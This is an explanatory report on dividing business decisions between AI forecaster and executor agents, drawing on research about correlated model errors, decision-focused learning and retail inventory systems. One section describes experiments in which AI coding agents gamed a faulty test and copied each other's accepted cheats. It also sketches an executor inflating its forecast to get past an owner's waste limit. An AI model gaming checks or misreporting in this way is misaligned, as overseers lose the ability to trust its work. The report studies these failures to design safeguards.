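The small model catches slightly more of the leading model's errors but raises over five times as many false alarms. Strong models share a larger proportion of their errors than weak models do, but they are wrong together much less often, so low error correlation is a poor reason to choose an inaccurate forecaster.

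The closest evidence on forecasting comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

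However, Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the figure includes luck that no forecaster could avoid. Two forecasters who both correctly gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without making a mistake. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias.

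Spiro's suggested explanations are shared training text, similar training on human feedback, and a similar architecture. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) offers some support for the first. Errors about the features of 300 writing systems had average correlations above 0.9 across models from four developers, and the main thing the models had in common was text from the web. Hossain and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation by training three small models on preferences. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, so this kind of training doesn't seem to be the cause by itself.

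Two models' errors can also be weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. With so few tasks, the uncertainty around 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36. An operator should measure the correlation on its own past decisions, and needs a few hundred of them for a good estimate.

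Comparing how two models write may help an operator choose a pair to test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended questions. Two models share patterns if their answers compress much better together than separately. On ten other benchmarks, the pairs that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much shared failure, after correction for chance, as the pairs that shared the most. Differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict shared failure. The forecaster could also be something other than a language model. For example, a statistical model fitted to the shop's own door counts would share no training text with the executor.

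### Adding a third model, or a fifteenth

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the right answer when a model had it.

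Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't show how often a larger group fails together. For example, three agents can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and never all fail together. This happens if exactly two are wrong in three quarters of cases and none in the rest. With the same error rates and still no correlation between any two, all three can instead fail together in a quarter of cases, if exactly one is wrong in the rest. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that the pairwise correlations implied, although this result rests on only 17 problems.

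### Working from the same evidence

Even very different models will make the same mistake if both rely on till records that leave out lost customers. More generally, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if all agents start with the same evidence, no conversation between them can add information about the outcome. A second agent may still catch something in the evidence that the first one missed, but so might the first agent on a second reading.

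Shared prompts can link errors too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when it answered each one independently. A link appeared when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An operator that gives both agents the same misleading example of a busy Friday could therefore get the same mistake from both.

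The remedy is to give the forecaster evidence the executor doesn't have, such as the queue count, and to write its prompt separately. This only helps if the executor uses what the forecaster reports, and it may not. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a decision among several agents and let them debate, the agents scored below random guessing among the four options.

### Reading the other agent's reasoning first

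Agents lose independence when one sees the other's answer before forming its own. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a model's judgment moved toward an earlier score it had seen, even when instructed to ignore it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when discussion lowers agents' average accuracy. Let a be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent that was wrong, and b the chance that it misleads one that was right. If these chances are constant, average accuracy falls whenever it starts above a / (a + b). Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, so discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. The threshold is then 0.75, and agents that start out 80 percent accurate drop to 78 percent because their right answers initially outnumber their wrong ones four to one.

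An operator can avoid this by having the forecaster record its figure before it sees the executor's. Pavlíček and colleagues built a similar safeguard into a fact-checking procedure. Two agents proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor judged what each quotation established without seeing which side had proposed it. The results depended almost entirely on the auditor's model. Two versions with the same auditor agreed on 85 to 95 percent of claims, while versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on 72 to 75 percent.

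This suggests that the auditor was making its own judgment. It doesn't show how much hiding the proposed side from the auditor helped, since every version hid it. Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the verdicts more independent. The errors of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

### Rewards for agreement

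A forecaster also has little reason to report a different figure if its score depends on matching the executor. Two independent agents that are each right 80 percent of the time agree in 68 percent of cases. A forecaster that earns one point for each agreement would average 0.68 points by reporting its own view, but could earn one point every time by copying the executor. Members of a group that must settle on a joint forecast, like the German tax forecasters, face similar pressure to agree.

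Training can also reward shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often keep a training example only if enough AI judges agree on it. Mistakes that several judges share pass this filter more easily than mistakes made by only one, and the next model may learn them.

The operator can remove this incentive by grading each agent against the outcome and giving no points for agreement. Giving points for disagreement would be no better, because the forecaster could earn them with false alarms.

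### Whether models favor their own answers

When a decision needs review before its outcome is known, operators often ask another model to do it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. This bias was present even when the judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced it by only about 8 percent.

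A model may recognize its own style even when its name is missing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger for answers the judge identified as its own. The bias persisted even when judges had to apply a detailed list of criteria.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is favoritism. A model that answers a hard question wrong will probably also struggle to judge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model, and counts only the difference as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that judges' uncertainty accounts for roughly 90 percent of the self-preference measured in earlier studies.

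For a business, it may not matter much whether a judge favors the executor or shares its mistakes, because a judge that believes the same false answer will mark it correct without any favoritism. Goel and colleagues found that a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after allowing for accuracy. A forecast of customer numbers can be checked without a judge, because the shop can wait a day and count the customers.

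### Cheating that spread from one agent to another

Agents that start out behaving well on their own can also come to behave alike through contact with each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expected.

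When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

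Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. The label may act as permission to cheat, and the code shows agents how. The first explanation has some direct support, because 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. The second would explain why agents also copied cheats that had been rejected.

Warnings worked better when the system had not already accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had accepted it. Starting a new session also reduced cheating. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 39 percent when a new agent took over with only written notes. The rate was 32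 percent among agents that had not seen an accepted cheat.

The effect wasn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The rates may not apply to forecasting, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't pass.

Something similar could still happen in a shop. Suppose the executor gets an oversized order past the owner's waste limit by inflating its forecast, and the log marks the plan "approved". A forecaster that reads the log could learn that inflated forecasts get approved. The forecaster still needs to see the executor's orders, but the operator can leave out the executor's forecasts, its reasoning and the approval marks.

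### When several agents did better than one

Teams of agents often beat a single agent that answers once, but they also use more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and a result was also available for a single model that answered several times and combined its answers. In 53 of them, the team had no advantage over the combined answer.

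Some advantages of using multiple agents remain when computation is equal. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of answering 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions with one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at similar estimated running times. Voting over repeated answers scored 68.7 percent and debate scored 70.0 percent. A layered system, in which copies of the model combined one another's answers, scored 71.4 percent. Each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points, but comparisons between methods are more precise because every method answered the same questions.

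*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team closer to a forecaster and executor, with one agent to plan, one to act and one to check. With the same number of model calls, the team did not beat a single agent. With two to three times as much computation, it only tied, at 73.9 percent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, with the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on total steps. The largest gain came on financial analysis, from dividing up the search for evidence among agents that studied the news, read company filings and assessed operations. The average score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a team with a coordinator, an increase of 81 percent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every team design scored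 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. In one example from the game, two of the three agents looked up information that the third could have found at once.

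## What the split costs in the quality of decisions

A forecaster that makes no mistakes can still cost a business money if it leaves out information the executor needs. For example, when the cost of a sandwich falls from 2 to 1, the shop's best order rises from 20 to 30 sandwiches, with an expected profit of 70. An executor that knows only the average demand, and orders that amount, has an expected profit of 63.33.

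The average is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a shop with slow and busy days from one that always has 20 customers. If the forecaster provides the full probability distribution, the executor can calculate the right amount to order, and the loss disappears.

The forecaster could also report a different single number, the 0.8 quantile of demand. This is 30, the right order when sandwiches cost 1, so the executor could order whatever number the forecaster reports as long as the cost doesn't change.

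| What the forecaster hands over | Order and profit at a cost of 2 | Order and profit at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The average | 20, earning 43.33 | 20, earning 63.33 |
| The 0.8 quantile | 30, earning 40.00 | 30, earning 70.00 |
| The full distribution | 20, earning 43.33 | 30, earning 70.00 |

The forecaster needs access to what the executor pays to report the right quantile every time. An operator that hides supplier discounts from the forecaster, to avoid giving it a reason to favor large orders, therefore needs the wider interface.

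How much information the executor needs from the forecaster depends on the decision. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that averages are enough when the total cost is linear in the unknown quantities. For example, to pick the cheapest delivery route, an executor needs only the average cost of each road. The newsvendor needs a quantile of demand. When a business orders several products together, sometimes no single set of demand figures leads to the best decision, so the executor needs the whole distribution.

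### Decision regret

Decision regret is the difference between what a decision earned and what the best decision would have earned in hindsight. When sandwiches cost 1 each and 30 customers come, an order of 20 earns 80. An order of 30 would have earned 120, so the regret is 40. Averaged over all days, the regret is 16.67 for an order of 20 and 10 for an order of 30. Avoiding the 10 would require knowing each day's demand in advance, so only the remaining 6.67 is a cost of the interface.

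Regret does not rise in proportion to forecast error. The true chance of a busy day is 33 percent. If the forecaster puts it at 21 percent, which is 12 points too low, the executor still orders 30 and the shop loses nothing. At 19 percent the error is only two points larger, but the executor orders 20 and the shop loses 6.67 a day.

### Training a forecast for the decision

Most businesses that split the jobs use predict-then-optimize. They train the forecaster to be as accurate as possible, and the executor then calculates the best action from the forecast. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecaster to minimize regret. The two methods give different results when reducing one forecast error means increasing another.

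For example, a shop might choose between two couriers each day. Courier A always charges 10, and courier B charges more in the rain. The forecaster predicts B's charge from the rain level, but its model can only fit a straight line.

| Rain level | B's actual charge | Most accurate line | Line with no regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 9.6 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 16.0 | 17 |
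| 4 | 18 | 19.2 | 20 |

The most accurate line has a total squared error of 14.4, and the other has 22. But on days with a rain level of 1, the most accurate line predicts that B will charge 9.6, so the executor books B and pays 12 when it could have paid 10. With the less accurate line, it always books the cheaper courier. Liu gives a similar example with two routes, in which relying on the better-fitting line means switching routes at the wrong point.

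Decision-focused training finds the second line in four steps:

1. The model predicts B's charge for each past day.
2. The executor's rule picks the courier that looks cheaper.
3. The training program looks up what that courier charged and subtracts the cheaper of the two actual charges. The result is the regret.
4. The program adjusts the line to reduce the average regret, and repeats.

The fourth step is hard because training programs usually make small changes and continue in whichever direction helps, but a small change may not affect the regret. If the prediction at rain level 1 rises from 9.6 to 9.9, the executor still books B and the regret stays at 2. Once the prediction passes 10, the regret drops straight to zero. Developers therefore train on a substitute for regret that changes more gradually, such as SPO+.

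The second step is slow when the executor's problem is large, because the program has to solve it again at every adjustment. In *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to approximate the solution. This made the process 2 to 10 times faster on various problems without losing accuracy. They also prove that for a large class of problems, a single-number forecast trained this way leads to the same decisions as a full distribution. As with the quantile, the training has to include the executor's costs.

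In the courier example, all of the regret comes from fitting a straight line. A model that could fit a curve would predict 4 and 12 correctly, so training for accuracy alone would lead to the right courier. Liu reports that, more generally, decision-focused training can do better when the model is too simple for the data, but can learn more slowly than ordinary training when the model can match the data. This is because it leaves much of the available information unused. Once the predictions for rainy days are above 10, for instance, it learns nothing more from those days. A business with a flexible forecasting model may therefore make better decisions by training the forecaster separately.

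### Training the order itself

A developer can also skip the forecast and train a model to output the action. Qi, Shi and colleagues did this at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*. Their model outputs how much of a product a warehouse should reorder when both demand and the supplier's delivery time are uncertain.

Training starts with past orders. The developers know when each delivery arrived and how many customers came, so they can calculate what the order should have been. Suppose deliveries come every seven days, storing a unit costs 1 a day, and keeping a customer waiting costs 3 a day. A unit meant for the sixth day would sit in the warehouse for five days, which costs 5. Without it, a customer would wait two days for the next delivery, which costs 6, so the unit is worth ordering. A unit for the seventh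 day would cost 6 to store, but going without it would cost only 3. The right order is therefore six days of demand minus the stock on hand when the delivery arrives. With demand of 4 a day and 5 units in stock, that is 19 units.

The developers pair each answer with the information the buyer had at the time, such as recent sales and the supplier's past delivery times. They then train a neural network to reproduce the answers from that information.

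Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, object that answers calculated in hindsight leave out how uncertainty should affect an order. In the sandwich shop, those answers would be 10, 20 and 30 in equal shares. A network trained to minimize its average squared error would output 20 whatever a sandwich cost, and would lose the same 6.67 as an executor that received only the average. The system Madeka and colleagues built for Amazon replays past demand in a simulator and trains the ordering model on the cash its orders would have made. They use the number of people who viewed a product's page to estimate how many sales Amazon missed while the product was out of stock.

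### Results at JD.com, Alibaba and Amazon

JD.com tested its integrated system for a month from March 30, 2020. The system ordered 1,052 products, in 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse. Marketing and retail staff had volunteered these products, so Qi and colleagues compared the combinations with an equal number of others that had similar demand and delivery times. Total inventory costs were 40 percent lower with the integrated system, and products were out of stock on 17 percent of days instead of 26 percent. The volunteered products already had slightly lower costs the month before, and allowing for that reduces the saving to about 37 percent.

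The 37 percent figure compares two whole systems, because JD.com's existing system not only forecast first and ordered second but also used different models. Qi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the split with past data on 24,333 food products. Two standard formulas with very simple forecasts cost 19 to 20 percent more than the integrated system. Two-step methods that used the same kinds of neural networks as the integrated system cost only 10 to 12 percent more, so a weak forecaster nearly doubled the apparent cost of the split. Even these better two-step methods were handicapped, because one treated each order as a one-off newsvendor problem and the other reduced its demand forecasts to single figures.

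Alibaba has the widest deployment. Xie, Hao and colleagues report in *DeepStock* (2026) that by October 2025 their system ordered every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. In a 2024 pilot, stock sat in the warehouse for 9.5 fewer days, but Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement. After a much wider rollout in April 2025, Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done under the same conditions. The new system held imported products for one day less and domestic ones for two days less, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out. The gain was larger for domestic products partly because their old ordering method was cruder. Some of the old system was already integrated, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split either.

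The fairest test is by Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. They used weekly sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, covering about 33,000 combinations of product and store. They trained one network to output orders directly and another, with nearly the same design and the same demand data, to forecast seven quantiles of demand, which a separate rule turned into orders. The integrated system earned 0.62 percent more than the split one over 85 weeks and 0.85 percent more over 156 weeks.

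Only part of that small gap is due to the split. The separate ordering rule planned just one week ahead, so it stocked up for Christmas without accounting for the cost of holding the leftovers in January. An executor that planned further ahead might have closed part of the gap with the same kind of forecast.

Across these tests, splitting appeared to do less harm to decisions when the split and integrated systems were otherwise more alike. All the tests concern retail stock, where a good forecaster has plenty of past sales to learn from, so the harm could be greater elsewhere. Even in retail, integrated systems don't always do better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks in which systems that learned to order stock by trial and error matched strong conventional rules only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than specialized rules.

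### When the executor's choice changes demand

A developer can use past demand to test any size of sandwich order, but not any price, because the shop's records show only what customers did at the price it charged. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) shows why separate training is riskier for pricing decisions.

Suppose a shop could sell 30 units at a price of 4, 26 at a price of 5 and 20 at a price of 6. Ignoring costs, its revenue would be 120, 130 and 120 respectively. A forecast that is 3 units too high at the price of 4 predicts revenue of 132, so the executor charges 4 and the shop earns 10 less than it would have at 5. A forecast that is 3 units too high at the price of 5 has the same squared error but leads the executor to choose the best price.

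The executor makes the problem worse because, in searching for the highest predicted revenue, it tends to choose prices where the forecast is too optimistic. This risk is greatest at prices the shop has rarely tried. Cristian and colleagues train the demand model so that its predicted revenue matches the actual revenue at past prices. They then choose the price with the highest worst-case revenue across all models that fit the data well. In their simulated pricing and product-selection problems, this method did considerably better than separate training.

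A business could use the worst-case rule without merging the two agents. The forecaster would hand over several demand curves that all fit the data, and the executor would choose the price that does best under the least favorable one. Some of the loss in pricing therefore comes from handing over a single curve.

### When the split costs nothing

In one important family of problems, the forecaster can hand over a single average without making decisions any worse. Economists and control engineers showed this in the 1950s and 1960s, and the result is now called the separation principle. It requires a linear system, where doubling an action doubles its effect; quadratic costs, where a miss of 10 costs four times as much as a miss of 5; and random disturbances that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

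Suppose a warehouse has x more units than it wants, but its count is unreliable, so x has mean m and variance v. The executor changes the stock by u. The warehouse pays the square of the remaining surplus plus r times the square of the change. The expected cost is

(m + u)² + v + ru²,

and the best change is u = −m/(1 + r). If the estimated surplus is 12 and r is 0.5, the executor should remove 8 units. The variance v raises the cost but doesn't affect the choice, so the executor doesn't need to know how reliable the count is.

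The same thing happens when the warehouse repeats the decision every day. Each day's best action is the current estimate multiplied by a number set in advance, which may differ from day to day. One engineer can design the estimator from the noise in the measurements while another works out the multiples from the costs, and neither needs the other's information.

Few businesses meet these conditions exactly. If the sandwich shop's loss were the square of the gap between its order and demand, ordering the average demand would always be right. But when a sandwich costs the shop 1, a missed sale loses it four times as much money as a leftover sandwich. The split can still leave the shop's decisions just as good, but only if the interface carries more than the average.

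### When actions change what the business can learn

The separation principle also depends on no action making the next estimate more precise than another would. This holds in linear Gaussian systems because the estimator receives the executor's action as an input and can subtract its effect. In papers from 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied systems where it doesn't hold, so an action has to produce a good immediate result and also provide information for later decisions. He called this dual control.

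A new branch of the sandwich shop, which will be open for two days, shows how much the second purpose can matter. Sandwiches cost 2 again and sell for 5. Demand is either 10 or 30 and is the same on both days, but nobody knows which it is. The forecaster correctly puts the chance of 30 at 35 percent. The till records only sales.

An executor that maximizes each day's expected profit orders an 11th sandwich only if the chance of selling it is at least 40 percent. The chance is lower than that, so it orders 10. It sells all 10, which doesn't show whether an 11th would have sold, so it orders 10 again. The branch earns 60 in total.

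If the executor orders 11 on the first day, the extra sandwich loses 0.25 on average. But the executor learns the demand, because the branch sells the 11th sandwich only if 30 customers came. On the second day the executor can order exactly the right number and earn 51 on average instead of 30. The average total for the two days is 80.75.

In the first case, the forecaster honestly reported an accurate forecast, and the executor made the best use of it for the day. The branch still lost about a quarter of what it could have earned, because neither agent was responsible for finding out more. The forecaster had already passed on the full distribution, so a wider interface wouldn't help. The executor also needs to know how its orders will change the forecast. With that knowledge and a two-day horizon, a separate executor would also order 11.

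Planning like this is easy over two days and two levels of demand, but for most realistic problems nobody can compute the exact answer, so businesses approximate it, for instance with scheduled test days. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, by Cristian and colleagues, brings part of the problem into training. It describes one system that learns which location to survey before it forecasts demand everywhere else, and another that learns how long an electricity producer should wait for a better forecast before committing to a schedule.

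### What an integrated system hides

If a system outputs only an order, its operator has no forecast to grade and cannot reliably infer one from the system's orders or profits.

Decision-focused learning produces a forecast, but the figures may mislead people who read them. Liu points out that in linear problems, multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. A model trained only to avoid regret could therefore predict that two couriers will charge 40 and 100 when they charge 4 and 10. The executor would still book the cheaper one, but a manager who used the forecast to plan a budget would set aside ten times too much.

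Integrated systems can also fail suddenly in conditions absent from their training. Maggiar and colleagues trained 200 versions of an ordering system, each on half a year of sales of 1,000 products, and tested them on later years that included an earthquake and the accompanying rush to buy. The median version earned about 2,200 per period, but the average was about −735,000 because a few versions bought more and more as stock piled up. The researchers fixed this by adding a training penalty for ordering more when stock was higher. A separate executor that sets a target and subtracts the stock on hand can't fail in this way, although its target may still be wrong.

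The Amazon comparison gives a rough idea of what a readable forecast might cost. If the sandwich shop gave up 0.62 to 0.85 percent of its profit of 43.33 a day to keep one, it would lose about 100 to 135 a year. A shop stuck ordering 10 loses that much in 7 to 10 days. The forecast would be worth its cost if, once a year, it helped the owner notice such an error a week or two earlier. This only works if the owner grades the forecast against a count of customers rather than the sales recorded at the till.

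### Keeping a readable forecast inside

Some retailers have tried to get most of the benefit of integration without giving up the forecast. JD.com's first integrated system forecast demand and delivery times alongside each order, and staff could look at these forecasts when an order seemed strange. But the system didn't calculate the order from the demand forecast. The two came from a network they only partly shared, so a sensible forecast could appear next to a bad order.

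JD.com's later system closes that gap. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe it in *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation*. The system moves stock from large regional warehouses to smaller ones near customers. One part of the model forecasts sales, and the next uses that forecast to set a target stock level and a safety reserve for each warehouse. A simulator then calculates the resulting lost sales and transfer costs. Training minimizes a weighted sum of those costs, the forecast error and any shortfall in the safety reserves. When a stock level looks wrong, staff can check whether the sales forecast behind it was wrong too.

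In tests on past data, the smaller warehouses met 58.6 percent of local demand under this system. Two older methods, which took demand forecasts as given, met 57.6 and 57.1 percent. But lost sales across the region were slightly higher, at 2.86 percent compared with 2.81 and 2.78. JD.com also reports saving about $22 million in transfer costs and $6 million a year in stock-holding costs. Those savings come from a rollout without a control group and include the effect of a new method for choosing which products to stock. Shen and colleagues add that JD.com found its first integrated system performed poorly when demand fluctuated, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on one good month in 2020.

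Alibaba's system keeps the forecast as an input. Its network outputs weights for five figures: recent and longer-term past demand, short-term and longer-term forecasts, and a constant. To calculate the order, the system multiplies each figure by its weight, adds up the results and subtracts the stock it already has or has ordered. For example, if the only nonzero weight were 1.2 on a forecast of 100 units, and the warehouse had 50, the system would order 70. Xie and colleagues introduced this structure to make training faster and more reliable, but it also lets an auditor grade the forecasts against later sales and separately ask why the network gave one of them a weight of 1.2.

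This arrangement is close to a split with a wide interface. A separate team or agent could train a forecaster only for accuracy, supply its forecasts and keep a record of them, while the ordering network learned how much weight to give them. In JD.com's version, training adjusts the forecast to reduce costs as well as errors, so the forecast may be less accurate than it could be. An operator can measure the difference by running a second forecaster trained only for accuracy and scoring both on the same days.

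Operators can also choose the balance themselves. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, blend several full probability forecasts and identify the blends that no other beats on both accuracy and inventory performance. Managers can then see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a cheaper blend. On sales data from Walmart and spare-parts data from the Royal Air Force, this method gave more balanced results than individual forecasts, a simple average or a blend chosen for only one goal.

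## What the split costs in effort and honest reporting

A forecaster that can report a full probability distribution is still of little use if it does too little research or slants its report. Economists have studied both problems in firms deciding whether the person who plans a project should also carry it out. Their models of effort assume that the employer can't observe how hard people work and must use pay to get good work.

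### One contractor or two

Lewis and Sappington (1997), in *Information Management in Incentive Problems*, study an agent who first gathers planning information and then works to keep a project's cost down. For example, a builder might inspect a site and find that the job will cost 80, when it could have cost 100. A builder who will also do the work can report 100 and keep the difference, or use it to work less hard. The employer's best contracts with a single agent therefore include some that reward savings extremely strongly and others that make the employer share much of the cost.

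If one person plans and another builds, the planner gains nothing from a padded estimate. In the model, this removes all the distortions in the contracts. The employer loses only the savings from having one person do both jobs, such as not having to learn about the site twice. The advantage of splitting the jobs would shrink if the builder could share the 20 with the planner.

Khalil, Kim and Shin (2006), in *Optimal Task Design*, study planning whose results the employer can't observe. Letting the planner carry out the project can help, because the planner then has a use for the information. But they find that partly integrating the two jobs encourages planning most. The value of the information doesn't rise steadily with integration, and the threat of giving the project to a second agent can make it easier to motivate the planner. The employer also changes the size of the project to make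 planning more valuable, and may invest more than would otherwise be ideal. A shop has less need of these measures for its demand forecasts, because it can check them against the number of customers the next day.

### When success at the first job changes the second

Schmitz (2012), in *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered*, finds that the choice between one agent and two depends on how success at the first job affects the second. In the model, the employer sees whether each job succeeded, can pay bonuses but not impose fines, and always wants full effort. Since a job sometimes succeeds even when nobody tries, the bonus has to more than compensate the agent for the effort, and economists call the agent's surplus a rent.

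Suppose effort at either job costs an agent 100, and each job has a 20 percent chance of success without it. Effort raises the first job's chance to 60 percent. It raises the second job's chance to 60 percent if the first succeeded, but only to 40 percent if the first failed. To get effort at the second job, the employer must offer a bonus for succeeding at it. The bonus must be 250 if the first job succeeded and 500 if it failed, because effort makes half as much difference after a failure. The agent's expected rent from the second job is 50 if the first succeeded and 100 if it failed.

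An agent who does both jobs can therefore gain from failing at the first. To offset this, the employer has to add 50 to the reward for success. The first job succeeds 60 percent of the time, so the addition costs 30 on average. With two agents, the problem doesn't arise because the first never receives the rent from the second job. If effort at the second job is instead more useful after a failure, the larger rent follows a success. A single agent then has an extra reason to work at the first job, and the employer saves 30.

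| After success at the first job, effort at the second is | Expected pay, one agent | Expected pay, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| More useful | 350 | 320 |
| Less useful | 300 | 330 |

Forecasting could fit either row. A buyer who knows a festival is coming can gain more from negotiating a bulk discount, which favors two agents. For a routine product, a good forecast may leave the buyer little to add, which favors a single agent.

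The conclusion depends on the timing of the jobs. Schmitz explains that earlier work by Bolton and Dewatripont reached the opposite conclusion for jobs done at the same time, finding that two agents should do them if effort at one makes success at the other less likely. An experiment with 474 people supported their conclusion. Businesses forecast before they order, so Schmitz's version fits them more closely.

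Schmitz's *Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions* (2005) finds that the choice between one agent and two also depends on the project's value. In its model, success at the first job always makes effort at the second more useful, and the employer cares only about the final result. If the project is valuable, the employer wants effort at the second job even after the first has failed. This gives a single agent a reason to fail at the first, so two agents are cheaper. If the project is small, the employer pays for further effort only after a success, and a single bonus, paid only if both jobs succeed, motivates one agent to work at both.

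The second agent might bribe the first to fail, because the second agent's rent is higher after a failure. A project must therefore be more valuable to justify using two agents, but the result doesn't reverse. If the employer can wait before choosing the second agent, a better option for valuable projects is to keep the first agent after a success and replace it after a failure.

### How a biased forecaster blurs its report

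Splitting the jobs creates another problem if the two agents have slightly different goals. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then acts. The sender faces no direct penalty for any report, nobody can verify it, and the receiver can't commit in advance to a response.

Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000) works through a simple case in which the unknown quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. We can treat that quantity as demand, in thousands of units. The executor's target order is exactly what customers will buy. The forecaster has the true demand figure, but its target order is 0.1 higher, perhaps because its objective penalizes empty shelves. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and its target.

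Exact reporting can't last. If the executor believed every figure, the forecaster would report 0.6 when demand was 0.5. If the executor began subtracting 0.1, the forecaster would add more. Only a vague report is believable. In the most informative outcome, the forecaster reveals only whether demand is below or above 0.3, and the executor orders the middle of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65.

The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because that is where the forecaster is indifferent between the two possible orders. When demand is 0.3, its preferred order is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. It prefers the smaller order when demand is lower and the larger one when demand is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

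Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other two would take up 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.2.

The table converts Ottaviani's formulas into units. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared gap between the order and demand. Ordering 500 units without a forecast gives a typical miss of 289 units.

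| Forecaster's bias | Distinct reports | Typical miss if the executor orders | Typical miss if the forecaster orders | The same, with a cap on orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 81 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 176 | 100 | 93 |
| 200 | 2 | 247 | 200 | 171 |
| 300 | 1 | 289 | 300 | 232 |

With a bias of 100 units, the executor would do better to let the forecaster place the order and accept 100 units too many every time. The cap in the last column, 1,000 units minus the bias, is the best limit in this model. The cap helps little when the bias is small, but it makes handing over the decision worthwhile even at a bias of 300.

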